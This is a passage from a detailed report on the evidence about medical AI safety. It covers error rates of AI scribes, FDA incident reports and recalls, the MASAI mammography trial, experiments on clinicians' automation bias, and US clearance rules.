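In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 as major. They also found omissions for 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) and classed 286 as major. The author list shows that all seven researchers work for Tortus AI, a scribe company. The definitions are clear enough for others to use, but an outside group should repeat the count.

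The gap between 1.47% and 31.3% is misleading because the first rate is per sentence and the average note had about 29 sentences. If hallucinations fell on sentences at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^29). They probably cluster in the harder consultations, so the real share is likely lower. Biro and colleagues (2025) counted by note and found errors in 31 of 44 drafts (70%) from two commercial scribes. A hospital comparing scribes would learn very little from these published percentages and should have one reviewer apply one standard to every scribe.

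### Notes written by people

Clinicians make mistakes in notes too, with an average of at least one error and four omissions per note, according to estimates cited by Asgari and colleagues. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so their study can't show whether a scribe makes a clinic's records worse.

A few studies have compared AI scribes' notes with clinicians' notes. UW Medicine describes one in which 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes for quality without knowing who had written them. The scribes' notes scored lower in every respect, according to Fox and colleagues, who also point out that the rating scale has performed poorly elsewhere. When two people used it on the same 220 emergency notes, their scores hardly agreed (correlation 0.07). In another comparison, a scribe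 company reported hallucinations in 31% of its own product's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The company had little reason to exaggerate its product's errors, but to find hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes, it must have counted some things that most doctors would accept.

Results for summaries of hospital stays are also mixed. At NYU Langone Health in New York, a tool built into the hospital's records drafted summaries for 100 admissions. The drafts needed less editing than physicians' summaries but contained more errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. In a ten-week trial at Stanford, 11 physicians used a different tool, and its summaries had little potential for harm, TechTarget reports. Notes from these tools probably contain more invented details than clinicians' notes, but it is much less clear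 whether they are more dangerous overall, because busy clinicians also leave a lot out.

### Which step made the mistake

In most scribes, a speech recogniser such as Whisper passes a transcript to a language model, which writes the note. Fox and colleagues gave Scribe A the written transcript, so a speech recogniser can't have caused any of its errors. In one group of 53 findings, all from Scribe A, the clinician told the patient a likely diagnosis and the note left it out. These omissions must have come from the note-writing step.

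Scribes B and C took audio as input, which makes their errors harder to trace. Scribe C changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The speech recogniser may have confused the similar-sounding names, or the language model may have replaced an unfamiliar name with a common one. Anyone with access to the product's own transcript could quickly check which component made the error.

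Adding a readable step can also make the notes worse. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had the language model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note. Major hallucinations in 25 notes rose from 4 to 25, and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an earlier version that wrote the note directly. This was one company's attempt at one design, and better instructions might have fixed the problem. Still, the result is consistent with the usual argument for end-to-end training, that errors add up from step to step.

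A company can instead check the finished note, as Nabla does. Fox and colleagues report from a companion study that language models are fairly good at distinguishing notes with added or altered facts from clean ones. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For notes with a missing fact, they scored only 0.50 to 0.63. The more sensitive of two improved methods caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones.

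### Errors that patients found

Reports from clinics include some of the same errors. At a webinar held by Avant, an Australian organisation that insures doctors against legal claims, one doctor described an AI scribe that made up an entire neurological examination. Another scribe recorded a prescription for an oral contraceptive as being for a man, according to AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’*.

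In England, patients have caught AI scribes' errors that staff missed. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 accounts from members of the public. In one, staff corrected a wrong diagnosis in a summary only after the patient, who was also a health professional, pointed it out. The watchdog warned about such errors at the end of August 2026. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that English health services use 27 different scribes. One had dropped the first word of "null demyelination", so a test result showing no damage to the insulation around the nerves appeared to show damage. Another had replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one.

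Because people volunteered these accounts, they show that such errors reach patients' records but not how often. In *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians. Patients can't be relied on to catch the errors. In Healthwatch's poll of 4,039 adults, nearly 90% of those with a recent appointment weren't aware of any scribe, although many of their clinicians may not have used one.

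Some patients worried that scribes would misunderstand accents or speech difficulties. A British simulation, *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, found no significant effect of accent on the total number of errors. Speech difficulties remain a concern, because Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia.

### A summary tool that read one note in seventeen

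Some generative tools work from the written record instead of a recording. In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues studied one made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, in a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool wrote 706 summaries, drawing on an average of 5.8% of the patient's notes. The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single facts and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations.

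The main weakness of this estimate is the detector's accuracy. Physicians agreed with the detector on 96.95% of the facts they checked, but they checked only 295 facts from five summaries. If it were wrong equally often elsewhere, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every mistake were a false alarm, to about 15%, if every mistake were a missed hallucination. Even 9% is high for a tool that staff might use to catch up on a patient they have never met.

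The tool read only 5.8% of the notes, which may be less of a problem than it sounds, because hospital notes repeat each other heavily and a well-chosen few could contain most of what matters. But when the tool summarised the same case twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A tester who found no error in one summary would therefore learn little about the next.

### What 266 reports describe

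Many errors by scribes will never appear in a regulator's files. In Great Britain, for example, a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device. Regulators collect reports of problems with medical devices as part of post-market surveillance, the monitoring of devices after they go on sale. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and injuries that their device may have contributed to, and about malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals have similar duties, and anyone else can report problems voluntarily.

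Researchers searched the FDA's public database for reports about machine-learning devices and found 266 from January 2015 to October 2021, covering 25 products. They classed 175 (66%) as hazards, which could have harmed someone in other circumstances, and 43 (16%) as harm. Another 11 were near misses, in which a user caught the problem in time. Two of the harm reports described deaths, and more than half concerned extra X-ray exposure, usually because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it.

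The researchers also decided whether each problem came mainly from the device or from how someone used it. They relied on the cause the reporter gave or, if the reporter gave none, the most important event leading up to the problem. They attributed 248 reports to the device and 18 to its use.

Most of the device problems were unrelated to a trained model. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, many of them about moving arms, loose plates or scans that stopped halfway. In 203 reports, the device had failed to capture any data. Only 25 (9%) mainly concerned an algorithm that produced a wrong result, such as an inaccurate heart rate or an insulin dose that was too high.

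Ten of 18 reported use problems (56%) led to harm, compared with 33 of 248 device problems (13%). The reporting rules may explain part of this difference. Manufacturers must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but a harmless user mistake involves no malfunction or injury, so it may go unreported. The use problems in the database would then be mostly the harmful ones.

The line between the two categories can also be debatable. Five people used a home ECG device during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm", and one of them delayed going to hospital because of it. The result may well have been correct, because the heart can keep a normal rhythm while an artery is blocked. The manufacturer blamed the users, because the device looks for irregular rhythms and its instructions state that it doesn't detect heart attacks. A test of the algorithm's accuracy would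 not have revealed this problem, but a trial with ordinary people at home might have.

### A navigation system for sinus surgery

In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other incidents, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

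Most of those injuries allegedly occurred after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one reported case, a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. One alleges that Acclarent had set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims, and Acclarent denies them.

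Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong. It also said no credible evidence links the injuries to the product or its AI.

Integra has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is right about what the reports can prove. Reports rose from about 2.7 to about 25 a year. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports. Still, a ninefold rise after a software change is a good reason to investigate, and Integra could help by publishing the number of operations each year.

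Even if the system did show the wrong position, the machine learning may not have caused the error. Acclarent said the learned part identifies structures in the patient's anatomy and helps to calculate the shortest safe path between two points. Tracking the instrument is a separate task, which the product presumably already performed before 2021. Because the system works in stages, an engineer with the saved data from an operation could check the anatomy, the path and the tracked position separately.

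Reuters also describes a report alleging that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, labelled body parts wrongly. The report mentioned no harm, and the product's owner, Samsung Medison, said that it does not indicate any safety issue. It also describes at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each.

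### Recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product already in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. They counted a recall once for every device it covered, so one fault shared by five products would count as five recalls. According to the manufacturers, 109 of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, 44 were for delays or loss of function, and most of the rest were for physical or biochemical hazards.

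Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance for sale, about twice the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. Part of this gap probably arises because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall, which makes early recalls a larger share of the total. After adjusting for how long each device had been on sale, 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk in the second and third years was therefore about 1.6% a year, less than half the first-year rate, so recalls do seem to come early.

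Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), a study of 903 devices, also found more recalls where information about clinical studies was missing. Testing on patients would plausibly expose faults before a product goes on sale, but Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product was a large machine or only software. A scanner has many more parts that can break, and its maker may have had less reason to run a clinical study of the AI inside it.

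Ren and Caiani estimated that devices with use-related problems had 3.3 times the risk of recall, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.71, so there may be no difference. The US health department said it was "not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' numbers, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

Recall counts are a poor way to compare the safety of companies. A manufacturer that monitors its product carefully will find more faults, and may issue more recalls, than a careless competitor. Lee and colleagues also could not count software updates that fixed a fault but were not labelled as recalls, and an update is the natural way to repair a trained model.

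### What the reports leave out

The number of reports about a product depends on four things:

reports = uses × failure rate × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it

Usually only the number of reports is public. In the earlier example, a model fails badly on about 200 chest X-rays a year across 100 hospitals. If staff notice a fifth of these failures and report a tenth of those they notice, the regulator receives four reports. A model that failed a tenth as often, on 20 X-rays a year, would also produce four reports if staff noticed a fifth of the failures and reported all of those.

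Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. Everyone in the room sees a scanner arm move by itself. If a model fails to flag a pneumothorax, the radiologist may find it an hour later and not think the miss worth reporting, or the patient may die without anyone connecting the death to the software. This probably partly explains why algorithm errors made up only 9% of the 266 reports. More recently, Reuters found that at least 115 (8%) of at least 1,401 reports about AI products from 2021 to October 2025 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Neither figure is evidence that trained models cause less than a tenth of the harm.

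The reports also seldom describe the model. The researchers who studied the 266 reports had to read approval documents and marketing material to find out whether each product used machine learning. Manufacturers had written 241 of the reports, and nobody could check their accounts independently. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that it may receive several for one incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame.

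One of the 266 shows how much the missing details matter. It concerned software that uses a CT scan to estimate how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart. The software gave a heart attack patient reassuring values of 0.83 and 0.92. A second analysis gave alarmingly low values of less than 0.50 and 0.74, and the patient had an emergency procedure to open the artery. The product is staged, with a trained model that traces the arteries and a conventional physics program that then calculates the blood flow. The report didn't identify whether the model, the physics program or a poor scan caused the error, although someone with the saved tracing could have compared it with the scan.

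Incident data therefore can't show whether end-to-end products fail more often than staged ones. The navigation system and the artery software are staged, and most scribes are chains of models that are each end-to-end. Sonio Detect may be closer to a single end-to-end model, since it takes an image and returns labels, but one disputed report isn't enough to determine how often it is wrong.

If manufacturers kept the input, the output and the exact version of the model, engineers could investigate a failure by rerunning the case to see whether a model with fixed weights repeats the error. To estimate a failure rate, a hospital also has to check a random sample of cases, including those nobody complained about. For an AI scribe, that could mean comparing 300 randomly chosen notes with their recordings, which is impossible if the company has deleted the audio.

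## Clinical trials and whether clinicians catch errors

A randomised trial can measure whether patients are better off when a hospital uses an AI scribe. Researchers assign patients by chance to care with the scribe or to usual care, then compare what happens to the two groups. The difference between the groups includes the effect of clinicians, who catch some of the scribe's errors before they do harm but make others by trusting the software. Even a complete count of the scribe's errors would not measure that effect.

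A model's score when working alone can be a poor guide to how well clinicians perform with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from using it.

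### Three devices out of 1,357

Few medical AI products have a published trial. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which collects data on new patients. Twelve devices had posted results and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome directly affected patients, such as death, serious illness or a return to hospital. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

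The researchers used a program to search PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They used another program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of the devices. They then searched PubMed for papers that cite those numbers.

This method can easily miss trials. The FDA's summary won't contain the number of a trial that a company starts after clearance, and some summaries were not available in full. The search seems to have missed MASAI, a large Swedish trial of an FDA-cleared product, even though Abulibdeh and colleagues cite its early results. Their table of 34 trials includes none run solely in one country outside the United States, though they list one trial's location as unknown. The table also classes four trials as retrospective, so they probably found 30 prospective trials.

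Other counts suggest the general picture is right. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, and only six of their FDA summaries report a randomised trial. The share varies with the field and with what counts as a trial. According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 8.6% of orthopaedic AI products reported a formal clinical trial, and 22.8% reported no clinical testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't compare AI products with ordinary devices, many of which also reach the US market without a trial, so their figures don't show that AI products are less likely to have had one.

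### A hundred thousand mammograms

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial provides the strongest evidence so far for a trained image model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (January 2026), reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

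In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, a network called Transpara first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest, which made up about 90%. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
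| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Because this could lead radiologists to miss more cancers, the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram and others grew afterwards.

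MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that screening with AI was not much worse than standard screening, meaning that it did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41). The trial is good evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most women, but weak evidence that the software reduces interval cancers.

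The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here means the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that were found at screening. With about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists using the AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. This suggests that most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

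Detection has also improved elsewhere. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same share of women. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of software that marks possible growths during colonoscopy. Among the 685 patients, the software raised the share with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

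### Better on average, worse for some

A model can help radiologists find more cancers overall and still cause them to miss some that they would otherwise have found. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography model on old examinations of 115,973 British women whose later diagnoses were known. They then simulated replacing the second of two human readers with the model. The human and the model together found 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had found. The researchers classed 35 of those 40 as high risk.

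The overall result was 191 more cancers detected. Before removing the second reader, a screening service would also want to know whether the 40 were mostly faint shadows or included several obvious tumours of one rare type.

A failure like that could have gone unnoticed in MASAI. Suppose Transpara gave low scores to a type of tumour that affects 1 woman in 10,000, and the single radiologist then missed it too. That would add about five interval cancers to the AI group. If the software also helped radiologists find 16 others in time, the total would fall from 93 to 82, which is what the researchers observed. The confidence interval for the AI group's rate corresponds to between 65 and 102 interval cancers, so a difference of five would not stand out.

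Gommers and colleagues compared the interval cancers by type. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). This is reassuring about the dangers doctors already classify, but it can't rule out a failure in a hidden subgroup. A radiologist could look for one by rechecking the screening mammograms of the 82 women and noting which tumours were plainly visible and what score the software gave, much as the Adelaide team did with hip fractures.

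Researchers seldom publish details of the errors AI makes. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven studies of AI in breast screening, covering 447,676 examinations. Five reported errors only as missed cancers or false alarms. Only one reported whether the software had marked the wrong place, and only one reported technical errors.

A trial also tests a single version of a model. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, and its final results came out almost five years after the first woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Although the update is better on average, it moves some women from two readers to one, because under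 MASAI's rules the top score decides who gets a second radiologist. The trial has no data on these women.

### When the advice is wrong

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch the software's errors. Researchers test this safeguard by deliberately showing clinicians incorrect advice.

Sánchez's review includes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

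In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists with 15 invented breast cases. A language model wrote each case as a text report, and two radiologists checked it. Every trainee saw a supposed AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right for some cases and badly wrong for others, and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check in a year.

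| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Text reports: early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Text reports: advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected the advanced trainees far better than it protected the very experienced radiologists. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A text report already describes the lump, so a trainee who knows the rules can work out the right action and ignore the percentage. With a mammogram, the reader has to decide what the image shows, and the suggestion can influence that decision. The trainees' errors were also easier to catch because the wrong estimates differed from the right ones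 by at least 33 percentage points. When the estimates were wrong, advanced trainees' median confidence in them dropped from 5 out of 5 to 1, while early-stage trainees' confidence dropped only from 4 to 3.

Neither experiment shows how often this happens in a clinic. No patient depended on the answers, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a radiologist would see in practice. Readers who rarely see errors might be less alert to them, which would make the true effect larger, but it could also be smaller. People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

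Other experiments compared each reader with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Each group had so few readers that one unusually confident person could have changed its result considerably.

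A missing alarm may be more dangerous than a false one, because nothing prompts the reader to look again. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. If a model misses 10% of cancers and readers would miss 29% of those on their own, the AI and reader together should miss 2.9% of all cancers. If seeing the AI's clean result raises the readers' miss rate to 61%, together they miss 6.1%, about twice as many. The study had too few readers, and too many AI errors in its test set, to establish those exact rates. But a hospital shouldn't calculate the combined safety as though the readers' misses were independent of the AI's.

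### Chatbots and trained doctors

Doctors who know about this tendency, called automation bias, are still vulnerable to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice that half the physicians received for three of the cases, and that half's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower than the other half's. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it.

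Evidence from a working clinic is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers used a classifier to try to tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had been involved. The classifier did little better than chance, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, this result doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in an assessment.

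Telling clinicians to distrust the software can also lead to errors. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), endoscopists rejected correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Clinicians need a way to tell good advice from bad.

### Explanations and warnings

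Many developers hope that an explanation, often a heatmap for an image model, will help clinicians catch errors. Sánchez notes that these explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, that a tiny change to the image can alter them, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The chest X-ray study found plausible heatmaps for wrong diagnoses, which also suggests that an explanation may not reveal an error.

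Language models can give written explanations for their answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help, while the others saw GPT-4's answers in one of three formats, with any mistakes left in.

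| What GPT-4 showed | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no help | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians to spot and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the full reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The reasoning may instead have persuaded them to accept correct advice that they would otherwise have rejected. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often in the step-by-step format. The gain remained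 significant after one statistical adjustment for this, but not among the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, although it looks most like how doctors are taught to think. That result is based on about seven cases in which GPT-4's first choice was wrong, and the figure for step-by-step reasoning is based on only four. This is too little evidence to ban lists or require step-by-step reasoning.

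Warnings may help clinicians catch errors more than explanations do. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

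This is one of the few safeguards supported by a randomised trial. But the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors much more easily than errors they would have made themselves. If all four models make the same mistake about asthma, the light will be green even though the answer is wrong.

In a staged design, clinicians can also check an intermediate result, such as the tissue map on which the eye system bases its referral. These experiments are worth repeating with such a system to see whether clinicians catch more of its errors.

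### Practice without the machine

Clinicians are also a weaker safeguard if years of using AI erode their ability to work without it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced detection software. The share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

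The drop is probably more than random variation (p = 0.009), but the software may not be the cause. The patients whom doctors examined without the software after it was introduced may have differed from earlier patients. The periods compared, three months before and three months after, were also short enough that the season or a change in workload could have affected the result. A fair test would randomly assign some endoscopists to use the software for some months, then compare both groups working without it. Until somebody does that, the Polish result is a reason to keep checking how doctors perform without the software, but not proof that they lose their skills.

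### What a hospital can do

The easiest precaution is to run the model silently before anyone acts on its output. Sánchez reports that hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model without this step and before any independent evaluation. When researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A hospital with only 100 confirmed sepsis cases could have measured the model's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points.

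Kelly and colleagues ran such a silent test at two screening services in London. Google's model read the mammograms of 9,266 women in 2023, but its results did not affect their care. The model would have recalled far too many women at the threshold the researchers had set with data from around 2016.

| | Model, first threshold | First human reader | Model, after the reset | First human reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
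| Service 1, women recalled | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, women recalled | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data. The fixed threshold had failed, as it did for the hip-fracture model at Stanford, though here it produced extra alarms instead of missed cases. Raising the threshold helped, but at the second service the model still recalled twice as many women as the human reader. The study included only 73 cancers, too few to measure precisely how many additional cancers the higher threshold would miss.

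Hospitals also need rules for cases the model should not decide. In the London workflow, a second human reads any examination that falls outside the model's intended use or that the software fails to process. Based on reading counts in the older data, this would apply to about 7% of women. The rule is practical and inexpensive, but it doesn't cover images that the software accepts and then misreads, which cause most unexpected failures. Neither MASAI nor the London study tested a rule for those images.

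The evidence is better for AI as a second reader, but the benefits depend on how the readings are arranged. MASAI saved a great deal of work by having only one radiologist, who could see the software's marks, read most women's examinations. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that kept both radiologists and hid the AI's results from them. Examinations that the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading, and it prevents the initial readers from deferring to the AI. But it saves no initial readings, and the AI may still influence staff at the consensus meeting. A short-staffed hospital may reasonably prefer MASAI's arrangement if it regularly gives a random sample of low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist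 who has not seen the AI's result.

Monitoring can reveal a change in recalls much sooner than a rise in missed cancers. A service can count recalls within days, which is how the London team noticed its threshold problem. The larger London service found seven or eight cancers a week, so if the model's sensitivity for those cancers fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss less than one more a week on average. Kelly and colleagues warn that recall and detection rates varied so much from week to week that a gradual decline would be hard to see. Cancers that the human readers also miss may not be found until the next screening round, three years later in Britain.

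A change of equipment is a good time to test a model again. In the older British data, the model recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer machine, compared with 6.3% of women whose mammograms came from an earlier machine by the same manufacturer.

Finally, a hospital needs someone with the authority to switch the model off and a threshold for doing so. MASAI set a minimum in advance, requiring radiologists in the AI group to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The standard group found 5.0, so detection could have fallen by almost 40% without breaching that minimum, and a hospital would probably want a stricter one. It also needs enough staff to take over. A service that has cut its readings by 44% would need nearly 80% more reading capacity to return to two radiologists per mammogram. Neither MASAI nor the London study tested such a return. A hospital could rehearse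 it by scheduling a few days each month without the software, which would also show whether its doctors' unaided detection rate is falling.

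## What regulators ask for and who is held responsible

A hospital that can't test a model thoroughly itself has to rely on what a regulator required the manufacturer to show. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly require evidence about the finished product's output. None of the three requires a manufacturer to explain what the steps inside a trained network mean, or to repeat its accuracy test at each hospital that buys the product.

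### Clearance by comparison

More than 96% of AI devices reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, according to an American Hospital Association figure in 24x7. The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and has the same intended use. If the technology differs, it must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

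Two networks can be equivalent in this sense even if they rely on different features of an image, because the comparison covers their purpose and test results. So the FDA can clear a model whose parts nobody can test separately. It doesn't usually require a trial either, which is one reason so few of these devices have evidence on patient outcomes.

For some kinds of product, the agency adds conditions called special controls. For software that flags urgent scans, such as Annalise Enterprise, these controls require a test set with enough cases from each important group to estimate performance in that group. The regulation's examples of ways to define the groups include associated diseases and how the machine took the image. The requirement is demanding as written, but someone still has to decide which groups are important.

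### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again. The plan describes each change, assesses the risks, and explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it.

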